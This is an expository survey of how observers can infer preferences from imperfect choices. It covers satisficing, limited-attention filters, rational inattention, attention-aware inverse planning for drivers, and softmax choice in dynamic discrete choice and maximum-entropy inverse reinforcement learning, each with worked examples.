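An observer often can't see the order in which someone examines her options. If that order can change from one choice to the next, her final choices alone can't refute the claim that she satisfices, because whatever she took could have been the first option she looked at. In *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, Caplin and Dean (2011) propose collecting "choice process data", a record of what a person would choose at each moment if she had to stop then.

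In their model she always holds the best option she has examined so far, and stops as soon as she holds one that is good enough. If nothing on the menu is good enough, she examines all of it and takes the best option, where Ines would take the last. Three inferences follow, leaving ties aside:

- if she switches from one option to another, she prefers the new one, because she had already examined the old one;
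- if she holds an option and later leaves it, it is not good enough, because otherwise she would have stopped;
- if she finishes with an option that is not good enough, she has examined everything on the menu and likes nothing on it better.

Suppose Ines follows this rule and texts a friend where she would eat if she had to stop looking now. When only c and d are open, she names c and then d. The friend learns that she prefers d to c and that c is not good enough. He can then learn from her final choices on menus that include c. When she takes a over c, either a is good enough, and so better than c, or she has examined both and likes a more. By the same reasoning, she prefers b to c. The friend has no reason to infer from her messages that she prefers a to b, so he avoids the observer's mistake, though he doesn't learn that she prefers b to a.

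Unlike final choices, these data can refute the model. Suppose that another customer moves from c to d when only those two are open, but finishes at c when b, c and d are all open. Her move from c to d showed that c is not good enough and that she prefers d. Under the model, she would finish at c only if she had also examined d and found it no better, which contradicts the preference she had already shown.

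### An experiment with sums of money

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, collected provisional choices from students at New York University. Each option was an amount of money written in words as a series of additions and subtractions. The experimenters could assume that everyone preferred more money to less, so they knew the true ranking, but the students had to do arithmetic to discover it. A menu had 10, 20 or 40 options, each with three or seven operations. Most amounts were small, with a mean of about $4 and a maximum of $35.

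In the ordinary version of the task, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit, and only the final choice counted. In the provisional version, 76 students faced 1,066 menus and could change their selection at any time within two minutes. The computer picked a moment at random, and the sum they had selected at that moment counted. The students learned the moment only afterwards, so they had an incentive to switch to a better sum as soon as they found one.

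| Menu | Missed the best sum, ordinary | Missed the best sum, provisional | Aspiration level, ordinary | Aspiration level, provisional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sums, 3 operations | 7% | 11% | $10.05 | $10.17 |
| 10 sums, 7 operations | 24% | 47% | $8.41 | $6.34 |
| 20 sums, 3 operations | 22% | 26% | $11.73 | $11.22 |
| 20 sums, 7 operations | 56% | 59% | $8.39 | $8.92 |
| 40 sums, 3 operations | 29% | 38% | $16.38 | $15.15 |
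| 40 sums, 7 operations | 65% | 81% | $10.39 | $10.07 |

In the ordinary version, students missed the best sum almost 38 per cent of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 a round. Caplin and colleagues estimated each aspiration level as the amount that best separated the sums at which students stopped from those at which they kept searching. They assumed that all students had the same level for a given kind of menu, apart from random variation at each decision. They could estimate levels for the ordinary version too, because students clicked on sums before submitting a final choice.

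Most students did search one sum at a time. In the provisional version, 68 of the 76 moved from lower to higher amounts more consistently than random clicking would explain. On the hardest menus these 68 found the best sum in only 23 per cent of rounds, yet 86 per cent of their selections were consistent with always switching to a better sum. Someone inferring their preferences from final choices alone would often have been wrong, but could have learned a good deal from the switches.

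The estimated aspiration levels accounted for 78 to 90 per cent of decisions to stop or continue in the provisional version, compared with 50 per cent for stopping at random. Students who found a large amount early also stopped early, so they were not searching for a fixed time. They also missed the best sum too often to have examined every sum and made only arithmetic mistakes. Caplin and colleagues estimated how large such mistakes would have to be and simulated students who made them. On the hardest menus, the simulated students missed the best sum 44 per cent of the time and the real students 81 per cent.

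The experiment also bears on whether a satisficer is really a maximiser with search costs. In the ordinary version, such a maximiser would set her level so that

expected gain from examining one more sum = cost of examining it.

The length of the menu is not in this equation, so she should have the same level for 10 sums as for 40. But the students' level for simple sums rose from $10.05 with 10 sums to $16.38 with 40. If students valued every dollar equally, then given how the experimenters drew the amounts, the lower level is optimal when examining a sum takes effort worth about 32 cents, and the higher level when it takes effort worth about 6 cents. An economist who assumed optimal search would have to conclude that the same kind of sum took about five times as much effort to examine in the shorter menu. Caplin and colleagues suggest instead that the students may have brought a rule of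 thumb from everyday life, where people don't know in advance what is on offer and a longer menu gives them more to learn about.

Other evidence is less favourable to pure satisficing. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes while they chose under time pressure. People were good at picking the best of the items they looked at, but their rule for when to stop looking combined features of satisficing and optimal search. They also looked more often at certain parts of the display, which biased their choices.

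### Random search order

Outside the laboratory, observers rarely have a record of provisional choices, but they may know how often someone chooses each option from each menu. In *Satisficing and stochastic choice*, Aguiar, Boccardi Chalela and Dean (2016) ask what observers can infer from these frequencies about a satisficer who has fixed preferences and a fixed aspiration level but searches in a random order. As in Caplin and Dean's model, she chooses the best option if none is good enough.

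If the order in which a person examines the options can be random in any way, the model fits every possible set of choice frequencies. The analyst can call all the options good enough and attribute each option's share of the choices to how often the person examined it first. Aguiar and colleagues therefore assume that every option on a menu has some chance of being examined first. Every good-enough option on a menu then has some chance of being chosen, while an option that falls short has none if a good-enough one is available.

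Suppose Ines is equally likely to come to the open cafés in any order. When all four are open, she eats at a, b and d a third of the time each, and never at c. If only c and d are open, she always eats at d. An observer who knows her frequencies for every menu can tell that a, b and d are good enough. If several cafés were not good enough, he could rank those, because she compares them all when no good-enough café is open.

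He still can't rank a, b and d. If café a puts up a bright sign and becomes the first one she notices on 80 per cent of days, she will eat there on 80 per cent of days. An analyst who assumed that she eats most often at the café she likes most would conclude that a is her favourite, although it is the worst of the three.

Choice frequencies can show that someone is not a satisficer of this kind. Suppose a man always takes x when it is available, but splits his choices evenly between y and z when it is not. If he were a satisficer, the even split would mean that y and z are both good enough, so even when x was available he would sometimes examine y first and take it.

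But frequencies that fit the model do not prove that someone satisfices. A woman who compares all four cafés, finds a, b and d equally good and better than c, and picks among them at random could eat at each as often as Ines does. Aguiar and colleagues also consider a weaker model, which does not assume that every option is sometimes searched first and requires only that the probabilities of the search orders stay the same from menu to menu. Under that model, a satisficer cannot be distinguished from a maximiser whose preferences vary at random.

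Even the probabilities of different search orders may change when options are added. Rubinstein and Salant asked 131 students to imagine editing a law journal with time to read only three of seven arbitrarily numbered papers. About 39 per cent chose papers 1, 2 and 3, and 19 per cent chose the first, middle and last. Only 14 per cent would have read paper 5. In a list of nine, paper 5 would be in the middle, and more people might read it. Adding two papers could then make paper 5 more likely to be published, which can't happen if the probabilities of the search orders stay the same.

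When the frequencies come from many people, their aspiration levels may differ too. *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (2024) shows how to put limits on the distribution of levels if everyone agrees on the value of each option. Suppose everyone values the four cafés as Ines does, and b meets everyone's aspiration level. If 30 per cent of customers eat at a when all four are open, at least 30 per cent have an aspiration level of 5 or less. But this method uses the values of the options to learn about the levels, and an observer who wants to learn preferences does not have those values.

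### When the aspiration level moves

Suppose Ines's aspiration level can change, as Simon thought such levels do, and rises to 8 on days when she has time for a long lunch. When a and b are open, she eats at a on an ordinary day and walks on to b on a leisurely one. An observer who doesn't know her level has changed will think she is inconsistent or has changed her mind.

The satisfaction level might also depend on the menu. Frick (2016), in *Monotone threshold representations*, treats a model of this kind as a special case of Simon's theory. Her chooser departs from maximising by an amount that depends on the menu and never shrinks when options are added. Research on "choice overload" prompted this idea. An observer who accepts the model should put more trust in choices from small menus. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) models repeated choice with a fixed satisfaction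 level but changing estimates of the options. When the agent abandons an option, its estimate of that option returns to the satisfaction level, even though the agent has not discarded any data. The paper suggests testing this prediction in animals and people, but does not fit the model to behaviour.

An observer who knows when the aspiration level changes can use the change to rank options that were all good enough before. On leisurely days only b is good enough for Ines. Suppose that when b is closed she looks at every open café and goes back to the best. She then chooses d over both a and c, and a over c. Her choices on those days reveal her true ranking, which is b, d, a, c.

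This works because she compares the cafés when they all fall short. If she took the last one instead, her choices at a level of 8 would show only that b is better than the rest. To rank d against a, the observer would also need to see her choose at a level between 5 and 7, and to rank a against c, he would need to see her choose on ordinary days, when her level is 4. At each level, he would have to see her walk in both directions.

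Caplin and Dean give conditions for combining evidence from different settings, such as different displays of the same goods. They allow the search order and the aspiration level to vary between settings but assume that the preference stays the same. An observer can then learn someone's ranking where search is easy and her standards are high, and apply it where search is hard.

Conflicting evidence from two settings could refute the assumption that the preference stays the same. But a preference among options that are all good enough can change without affecting what someone chooses. Perhaps Ines prefers b to a only when she has time to enjoy it, and prefers the quick lunch at a on ordinary days. On those days she would still eat at whichever of the two she came to first.

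## Inferring preferences when some options go unnoticed

Ines could reach every open café on her street by walking on. Other options are out of reach until a person thinks of them. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2018) gives an extreme case in *Bounded rationality abounds in models, not explicitly defined*. One night he did not register a patent for a cure for all cancers. The cure can probably be worked out from basic physics and published biology papers, so nothing physical stopped him from writing it down. The obvious explanation is that he could not have worked out the cure, but an observer who counted the patent among his options would have to conclude that he does not want cancer cured, or that he is too modest to want the money and fame.

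### Short lists of actions

Models of choice usually avoid this absurd conclusion by leaving such actions out. The shopper in an economist's model picks perfectly from a few goods or lotteries. She cannot invent a new product, look online for a substitute, beg, or make friends with someone who already has what she wants. Armstrong argues that this short list is itself a model of bounded rationality, though the economist calls the shopper fully rational. He doesn't object to limiting the options this way as long as modellers know they are doing it, but he thinks the limit is wrong about real people and that more sophisticated models will have to drop it.

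Models of choice commonly treat the available options as the ones the chooser considers. The perfectly rational agent described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has complete information about the available options, and the modeller decides what those are. For example, a modeller might describe Nora and Tomas as choosing among three resorts, though either could also have stayed at home or swapped houses with a stranger. Herbert Simon's 1955 paper is an exception, because it uses one symbol for the available options and another for those the chooser considers.

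The omission is often harmless. If Nora noticed both Alder and Birch, taking Alder shows that she prefers it to Birch, however many other holidays she failed to think of. Her choice is not evidence about those other holidays, or about how well she chose overall. The analyst can go wrong when his list of options differs from hers. His list is too long if it includes the cancer patent. It is too short if it covers only the bottles in a wine shop and "no wine", when a customer leaves empty-handed because he has a better bottle at home. The analyst would then wrongly infer that the customer doesn't care for wine.

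In a comment on the post, Daniel Filan defended short lists. He takes the list to describe the actions a person is choosing between, not all those that are physically possible, so he considers a short list a vital part of any account of human limits. Armstrong replied that people have a few obvious actions and many more that they might think of with some effort, rather than a fixed number that they can all consider with equal ease. Filan suggested that the list could change over time, with "try to think of more possible actions" as one of its entries, but admitted that modelling how people discover actions would be daunting. Economists face the same difficulty. In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, Hammond (2026) treats decision problems that grow over time in ways nobody can model in full detail, whereas the usual theory assumes a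 complete and correct model from the start.

An analyst can also keep the action on the list and limit what the person knows about it. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, models boundedly rational agents as people who do not know all the logical implications of what they know. On this approach, Armstrong can type the string of characters that describes the cure, but he doesn't know which string it is, just as the woman betting on a digit of π doesn't know the digit. His failure to type it is still no evidence about whether he wants a cure. Giving money to a cancer laboratory, however, would be good evidence that he does.

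Armstrong also makes the stronger claim that, compared with a rational agent, people achieve their goals barely better than agents acting at random. Whether this is true depends on how success is measured. A chess professional and someone who moves at random are about equal when measured by their results against a very strong program, because both lose almost every game, but the professional will beat the random player every time. Armstrong gives no measure, though he doesn't need one for his argument about the patent.

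### The attention filter

Armstrong shows that an observer needs to know which options a person considered. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) ask how much of this an observer can work out from choices alone. In their model, a person has a complete and transitive preference and chooses the best option in her consideration set, the set of options she looks at. The observer sees the menu and her choice, but not the consideration set. Without a further assumption, he can learn nothing about her preference, because she may have chosen each option only because she noticed no other.

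Their assumption concerns what happens when an option disappears. Write Γ(S) for the consideration set when the menu is S. Γ is an attention filter if

Γ(S without x) = Γ(S) whenever x is not in Γ(S).

In words, removing an option she did not notice leaves her consideration set unchanged. This is plausible if she doesn't know she is missing anything, since she won't notice that the option has gone. It also holds for many everyday shortcuts, such as looking only at the first page of search results, the three cheapest suppliers, or the cheapest, the safest and the most fuel-efficient car.

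If removing an option that a person hasn't noticed leaves her consideration set unchanged, an observer can infer some of her preferences from her choices. Suppose she takes x from a menu, but takes something else once y is removed. If she had not noticed y, her consideration set would have stayed the same and she would still have taken x. So she noticed y, and since she took x anyway, she prefers x to y.

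Tomas is a good subject for this rule. He takes Alder when all three resorts are on the menu and Cedar when Birch is gone. It follows that he noticed Birch on the full menu and prefers Alder to Birch. On Alder and Cedar, where the classical method reached a contradiction, the new rule gives no verdict, since he may have overlooked one of them. Three rankings fit his choices:

| His ranking, best first | Menus on which he overlooks a resort |
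|---|---|
| Cedar, Alder, Birch | Cedar, whenever Birch is on the menu |
| Alder, Birch, Cedar | Alder, when only Alder and Cedar are on the menu |
| Alder, Cedar, Birch | Alder, when only Alder and Cedar are on the menu; Cedar, when only Birch and Cedar are |

All three rankings put Alder above Birch, but they agree on nothing else. Masatlioglu and colleagues count a preference as revealed only when every ranking that fits the choices agrees on it. They prove that the rule finds every such preference, provided the observer also infers that x ranks above z whenever x ranks above y and y above z.

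An observer can test the model by looking for a contradiction in these results. He will never find one with only three options, because the rule can only place the option chosen from the full menu above the others, but he may find one with four. Suppose a guest takes Alder from Alder, Birch and Cedar, but Cedar once Birch is gone, which implies that she prefers Alder to Birch. A new resort, Dell, then opens. She takes Birch from Alder, Birch and Dell, but Dell once Alder is gone, which implies that she prefers Birch to Alder. No fixed preference combined with an attention filter can produce both pairs of choices.

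### What a consistent chooser reveals

Nora's choices obey the weak axiom, so under perfect choice they reveal her whole ranking. Under the attention filter they reveal none of it, because we can infer that she noticed a resort she did not take only if removing it changes what she takes, and that never happens here. She may compare every resort and like Alder best. But she would make exactly the same choices if she liked Alder least and it advertised so heavily that she noticed nothing else when it was on the menu, provided Birch had the same effect when only Birch and Cedar were left.

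With three options, all 24 possible patterns of choice fit the model, and the observer learns more from the inconsistent ones. He can infer one preference for each resort that the guest picks over her full-menu choice when she sees only those two. The six patterns that obey the weak axiom reveal nothing. Twelve others, including Tomas's, reveal one preference, and the remaining six reveal two. In those six, the guest takes one resort, say Cedar, from the full menu but never from a pair. She must prefer Cedar to both of the others, since removing either one changes her choice. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest that such a person searches harder when the decision is difficult, and finds the less visible Cedar only when she has to decide between Alder and Birch.

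An observer who allows for unnoticed options cannot infer preferences from consistent choices, which sometimes prevents a mistake. He will not wrongly conclude that Ines prefers café a to café b. But he will also learn nothing about the preferences of the 195 knitters whose choices fit a single ranking, even if most of them compared every dress.

An observer can learn more by adding data or assumptions. If an eye-tracker shows that Tomas looked at Cedar before taking Alder from the full menu, he prefers Alder to Cedar, so he must have overlooked Alder on the day he took Cedar from those two. The observer might also assume that people always notice at least two options. People would then notice both options in every pair, and Nora's choices from the pairs would reveal her full ranking. This assumption must be false for Tomas, because his choices from the pairs form a circle.

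Masatlioglu and colleagues argue that classical revealed preference already relies on the strongest possible assumption about what people notice, namely that they notice every option.

### A supermarket with two aisles

Some economists hope to judge what is good for people without any model of how they choose. In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious criterion, under which one option is better for a person than another if, when both are available, she sometimes chooses the first and never the second. Masatlioglu and colleagues built an example in which this criterion implies the opposite of a customer's true preference.

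Suppose a supermarket sells four brands of washing powder. Each aisle holds two brands, but Blue and Green come in boxes too big to share an aisle. The staff always put Blue and Red in the front aisle when they are in stock. White goes there only if space is left after the other brands are placed. A customer likes White best, then Green, then Red, then Blue, but she never goes beyond the front aisle.

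| Brands in stock | In the front aisle | She takes |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, Green, Red, White | Blue, Red | Red |
| Green, Red, White | Green, Red | Green |
| Green, White | Green, White | White |
| Blue, Green | Blue | Blue |

She never buys Green when the shop has Blue, because Green is then in the back aisle, but she sometimes buys Blue when the shop has Green. By Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, Blue is therefore better for her than Green, but the attention rule correctly ranks Green above Blue. She switches from Red to Green when the shop has no Blue, so she prefers Red to Blue. She switches from Green to White when the shop has no Red either, so she prefers Green to Red, and therefore to Blue.

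Bernheim and Rangel wrote that if an analyst knows a person believes she is choosing from a set of options different from the actual one, the analyst should take this into account. Their criterion would then not apply to brands in the back aisle. But an analyst who makes that correction is using a model of the customer's attention.

The attention filter can mislead too. Suppose a shopper looks at every jam on a shelf of three but at only two on a shelf of four, so that removing a jam she hasn't noticed can change which ones she considers. She takes plum from a shelf of four, having overlooked fig and cherry. When the shop runs out of fig, she notices the cherry and takes that instead. Under the rule, we would infer that she prefers plum to fig, which she has never looked at.

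Even a good fit would not show that inattention caused the choices. *Limited attention and models of choice* (Carpentiere and Petralia, 2025) shows that many other models of choice can be rewritten as special cases of the limited-attention model. Tomas could have eliminated Cedar because Birch had more stars and a lower price, or he could have failed to see Cedar whenever Birch was there. His choices would be the same either way. If he did eliminate Cedar, whether that counts as a mistake depends on whether he would stand by his rule about stars and prices.

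In a similar case from the marketing literature, a shopper chooses a cheap camera over an expensive one, but switches to the expensive one when the shop adds a worse camera at the same high price. Masatlioglu and colleagues can explain the switch by saying that the new camera draws her attention to the original expensive one, and they cite a 1994 experiment in which new products affected choices by changing which products people considered. Another explanation is that the worse camera gives her a reason to choose the better one at the same price. Under either explanation, the attention rule supports only the uncontroversial inference that she prefers the original expensive camera to the worse one.

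### Attention that costs something

The attention filter describes how a consideration set behaves but doesn't explain why some options are missing from it. One answer is that finding out about options takes time and effort, which people spend where they expect the most benefit. Economists call this rational inattention. A person first chooses how much to find out, then takes the best action given what she has learned. She may regret the action afterwards, but learning more would not, on average, have been worth the extra time and effort.

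Ordinary records of choice are a poor test of this idea because they don't separate what people want from what they perceive, as Caplin (2016) points out in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*. A better record shows how often a person takes each action in each situation, when the observer knows the situation but the person may not. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) shows which patterns of apparent mistakes in such data are consistent with people allocating costly attention optimally.

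Leena either drives to work or takes the train. The train is late on half of all days, at random. She can check the news before she leaves, quickly or carefully. Suppose an observer knows which trains ran late and how she travelled:

| | Ordinary days | Days with an important meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the train when it is on time | 80% | 90% |
| Takes the train when it is late | 40% | 20% |
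| Value to her of an on-time train, driving, a late train | $10, $5, $0 | $20, $10, $0 |

An observer who assumed that she always knew about delays would be baffled by her choices on ordinary days. She would seem to prefer driving to taking a punctual train on some days, and taking a late train to driving on others.

Caplin and Dean's first condition, "no improving action switches", requires each action to be the best one available, given how often each situation held when the person took that action. On the ordinary days when Leena takes the train, it is on time two times in three, so it is worth an average of $6.67 to her, compared with $5 for driving. On the days when she drives, the train would have been on time only one time in four, so it would have been worth an average of $2.50. Her choices meet the condition because she would do worse by switching in either case.

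The same condition can put limits on her preferences when the observer does not know the values in the table. Suppose an on-time train is worth 1, a late one 0, and driving v. Then v is at most 2/3, since she sometimes takes the train, and at least 1/4, since she sometimes drives. On meeting days she makes fewer mistakes, and the limits are wider, from 1/9 to 9/11. If she always knew whether the train was late, her choices would show only that v is between 0 and 1. Her mistakes therefore help the observer measure her preferences, as long as she makes them for the reason the model assumes.

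Like Nora's ranking, these limits depend on the assumption that she is not indifferent, since an indifferent person would satisfy the condition whatever she did.

The other condition, "no improving attention cycles", compares decisions with different stakes. It requires that Leena could not raise her total pay-off, before subtracting the cost of attention, by switching the attention she gives to different decisions. Her average pay-off is $6 on an ordinary day and $13.50 on a meeting day, or $19.50 for one of each. She checks the news more carefully on meeting days. If she swapped the two levels of care, she would get $6.75 on an ordinary day and $12 on a meeting day, or $18.75 altogether. The swap would lower her pay-off and leave her total cost of attention unchanged, so her behaviour satisfies the condition. If she had instead checked more carefully on ordinary days than on meeting days,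 swapping would have raised her pay-off, and no cost of attention could have explained her choices.

Caplin and Dean prove that data are consistent with some cost of attention if and only if they meet both conditions. If the analyst knows the pay-offs, as an experimenter who sets the prizes may, he can then work out limits on that cost. On an ordinary day, more careful checking would bring Leena another $0.75, but she doesn't do it, so it must cost her at least that much. On a meeting day it brings her another $1.50, and she does it, so it costs her at most that. If ignoring the news costs her nothing, her ordinary checking costs no more than $1, because she could get $5 without looking at the news.

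The analyst has to assume that the traveller knows how often trains run late and draws the right conclusions from what she reads. If she greatly overestimates the risk of a delay, she might drive on days when the train has a 0.6 chance of being on time. The analyst would then infer that driving is worth at least 0.6 to her, although its real value may be much lower.

Costly attention also explains why people may ignore an option. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice* shows that a person who allocates attention optimally will generally leave some actions unused. If a ferry were Leena's best way to work on one day in 200, checking its timetable every morning might never be worth the trouble. She would then never take it, even on the days when it was best, but an observer could not conclude from this that she dislikes boats. Her consideration set would depend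 on what she expected of the ferry before looking. A consideration set chosen this way is normally an attention filter, since removing an option she had already decided to ignore gives her no reason to look at anything new.

### Drivers who don't see the ice

Unlike Leena, who makes one decision a day, a driver makes many in a minute, and what the driver fails to notice affects all of them. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, try to infer from a driver's movements which objects on the road she tends to ignore. Inverse planning uses a model of how a person plans to infer the causes of her actions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function in this way, and the usual versions assume that the person sees the whole situation.

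In Banerjee and colleagues' model, the driver begins with a simplified picture of the road that contains only some of the objects on it. She plans perfectly for the road in the picture, then carries out the plan on the real road. Each picture has a score:

score = reward the plan would really earn − number of objects in the picture + bias

The bias is a sum of weights, one for each object in the picture. A negative weight for ice means the driver tends to ignore ice, perhaps because she learned to drive in southern California. She picks a picture with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, so she usually picks one with a high score.

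Suppose that including a certain ice patch in her picture would improve her plan by 5 points, and that attending to it subtracts 1. Without a bias, the picture with the ice scores 4 points more than the one without it, and she is about 55 times as likely to pick it. With a weight of −10 for ice, it scores 6 points less, and she ignores the patch more than 99 per cent of the time. But if the patch lay beside parked cars and overlooking it would lose her 50 points, she would still attend to it with the same weight. One of the simulated drivers behaves like this, crossing one patch of ice and avoiding another. With a weight of −100, she drives over both and risks hitting the parked cars.

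The score requires the real value of each plan, which depends on objects that the driver may leave out. Calculating it would mean looking at everything before deciding what to look at. The model therefore makes most sense as a description of habits tuned by experience. In that reading, the weights represent habits that fit the present road badly.

The researchers first tested the method on a grid where a driver earns 100 points for reaching her goal and loses 100 for hitting a parked car or a wall, 10 for hitting a traffic cone, and 1 or 2 for each move. Driving on ice carries no penalty, but the car slips sideways with probability 0.4. They simulated 1,000 drivers with random weights between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars, and recorded 125 trips by each in 25 different layouts. They then looked for the weights that made those trips most probable.

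The estimates were close to the true weights for ice and cones but less accurate for parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so bad that even a driver with a strong tendency to ignore parked cars will usually attend to them. Her bias then has little effect on what she does, so the observer has little evidence of it.

In another test, Banerjee and colleagues took 100 trips by a driver who tended to ignore ice and analysed them with a program built on the assumption that she saw everything. The program was given her real rewards, but could add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust how random her choices were and how much she cared about later rewards. In effect, it could explain her route only as a liking for ice or as partly random behaviour. Even its best fit was poor. The real driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the inferred driver mostly crossed only one, moved more erratically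 and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The researchers had picked this layout to show that the standard method can fail, so the test doesn't measure how often it does. The attention model fitted the trips better, as expected, because it had generated them.

The last test used ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company, chosen because the driver had to merge, change lanes or give way. A neural network already trained to drive controlled one car, and the other vehicles moved as they had in the recordings. The network saw only one other vehicle in each trip. Which one it saw depended partly on three biases related to how the vehicles were moving, such as the direction they were heading. For 215 simulated drivers, the method reliably recovered the strength of these biases from 80 trips each, or about 12 minutes of driving per driver.

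All the drivers in these tests were simulated, and each kept the same mental picture for a whole trip, whereas a person would probably notice a car that suddenly braked in front of her. The researchers also assumed they knew the drivers' reward function and used it to infer what the drivers overlooked. An observer who wants to learn preferences would have to estimate what drivers want and what they overlook at the same time, which would be easier in some layouts than in others. A driver who ignores ice and one who enjoys skidding will both cross ice on their shortest route, but only the one who enjoys skidding will go out of her way to reach it.

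## Inferring preferences from noisy choice

The most widely used model of imperfect choice assumes only that people choose better options more often than worse ones, and that their choices vary more when the options are close in value. It doesn't specify why people miss the best option, unlike models of satisficing, in which they stop searching before they find it, and models of inattention, in which they never notice it.

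The idea comes from experiments in which people judged which of two lights or two sounds was stronger. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe the simplest version, which the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. The probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. If pay-offs replace strengths, a person choosing between 2 and 1 takes the better option two times in three. The rule doesn't work when pay-offs are negative. Adding 10 to both pay-offs also lowers the probability of choosing the better option to 12 in 23, barely more than half, even though it still pays 1 more.

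Softmax choice avoids both problems by using exponentials:

probability of taking x = exp(λ × u(x)) ÷ sum of exp(λ × u(y)) over every option y on the menu.

Here u is the person's utility function, and exp(z) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The positive scale λ determines how closely her choices follow her utilities. Economists call the rule logit, and machine-learning researchers often call someone who follows it Boltzmann-rational.

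Suppose tea is worth 2 to Anna and coffee 1. At a scale of 1, the two exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so she takes tea with probability 7.39 ÷ 10.11, or 0.73. At a scale of 2, they are 54.6 and 7.39, and the probability rises to 0.88. With a scale near 0, she takes each drink about half the time, and with a very large one she almost always takes tea.

### The scale problem

For two options, the formula simplifies to

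ln(probability of tea ÷ probability of coffee) = λ × (utility of tea − utility of coffee).

The left-hand side is the log-odds, which an observer can estimate by counting choices. If Anna takes tea on 88 per cent of mornings, her log-odds are about 2. The utility gap could be 1 and the scale 2, meaning she cares a little and chooses carefully, or the gap could be 2 and the scale 1, meaning she cares more but chooses less carefully. Watching her for more mornings won't distinguish these cases, because both give the same probability for every possible record of her choices.

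Adding a third drink doesn't solve the problem either. If tea is worth 2 to Anna, coffee 1 and juice 0, then at a scale of 2 she takes them with probabilities 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The probabilities would be the same if her utilities were 4, 2 and 0 and her scale were 1. The observer can therefore tell that she prefers tea to coffee by as much as she prefers coffee to juice, but not by how much. He would learn less from a perfect chooser, who would take tea every time and show only that it came first.

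Observers usually fix the scale by setting it to 1 or by using something whose value they know, such as money. If Anna chooses tea and coffee equally often when coffee is 60 cents cheaper, tea is worth 60 cents more to her. Without a common measure like this, comparisons between people are unreliable. Ben takes tea on 73 per cent of mornings, but he may prefer it to coffee as strongly as Anna does and choose less consistently.

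### Noisy choice over many steps

Daniel McFadden, an economist, applied the formula to single choices, such as the choice of a route to work. In 1987 John Rust extended it to decisions whose consequences unfold over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the research that followed in economics, where it goes by the name of dynamic discrete choice, and the parallel research in machine learning. In both fields, the person applies softmax choice to the long-run values of her actions:

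value of an action = reward now + β × expected value of the next state

value of a state = (1 ÷ λ) × ln(sum of exp(λ × value of each action)).

The discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much the future counts. The second line is the soft Bellman equation. In the ordinary Bellman equation, a state is worth as much as the best action in it, and the soft version approaches this as λ grows.

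For example, suppose the translator's rewards are as before: 4 for translating when rested, 1 for translating when tired, and 0 for sleeping. Suppose also that the scale is 1 and that two evenings remain, which count equally. If she is tired on the last evening, translating is worth 1 and sleeping 0, so she sleeps with probability 0.27. Starting that evening tired is worth ln(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.31 to her, and starting it rested is worth ln(e⁴ + e⁰) = 4.02.

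If she is tired one evening earlier, translating is worth 1 + 1.31 = 2.31, because it leaves her tired again, and sleeping is worth 0 + 4.02 = 4.02. She therefore sleeps with probability 0.85. An observer who treated this evening as a single choice would again wrongly rank sleeping above translating, this time by about 1.7.

Machine-learning researchers often derive the same equation by giving the agent a bonus for varying its actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents this derivation alongside the economists', in which the person's rewards include a part the observer can't see. Rawat and Rust point out that it is unclear why people would care about variety for its own sake.

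### Recovering the reward function

The likelihood of a reward function is the probability it gives to everything the observer saw. If Anna takes tea on 73 mornings out of 100, the observer can try different values for her scaled utility gap and keep the one that makes this record most probable, which is ln(73 ÷ 27), or 0.99. For behaviour over many steps, he does the following:

1. He proposes a reward function.
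2. He solves the soft Bellman equation to find how probable each action is in each state.
3. He multiplies together the probabilities of the actions the person took.
4. He adjusts the reward function and repeats the process until the product stops rising.

Step 2 is slow when there are many states. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed in 1993 how to avoid most of it by estimating the action probabilities directly from the data.

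Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached almost the same method from another direction. They wanted to learn what taxi drivers in Pittsburgh look for in a route. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce the average features of the trips the drivers made. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, which is the most evenly spread, so as not to assume any preference that the data did not require. The result is softmax choice between whole routes:

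probability of a route is proportional to exp(reward of the route),

where the reward is a weighted sum of the features. A program finds the weights by comparing real trips with predicted ones. If drivers make fewer hard left turns than predicted, it lowers the weight on hard left turns, and it stops when the averages match. Rawat and Rust show that the matching weights are also the ones that maximise the likelihood.

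The data came from 25 drivers over 12 weeks and covered more than 100,000 miles. The researchers estimated the weights from a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4 per cent when the prediction was simply the fastest route. Only 53 per cent of the real routes matched the prediction over at least nine-tenths of their distance, although Rawat and Rust describe the 78.8 per cent figure as the share of paths predicted correctly. To give the weights a meaningful unit, Ziebart and colleagues converted them to seconds of driving by fixing motorway speed at 65 miles per hour.

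These results show that the weights predict routes fairly well, but the weights may not measure what the drivers wanted, since a habit shared by many drivers would also improve the predictions.

An example from the same paper shows how much the inferred preference can depend on details of the noise. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. Two share their first road and then divide, while the third is separate. In the maximum-entropy model, drivers use each route a third of the time. An older model also applies softmax choice at each junction, but it values each road as if the driver would choose perfectly from then on. In that model, drivers take the separate route half the time and the shared road half the time, so they use each of the two routes that share it a quarter of the time.

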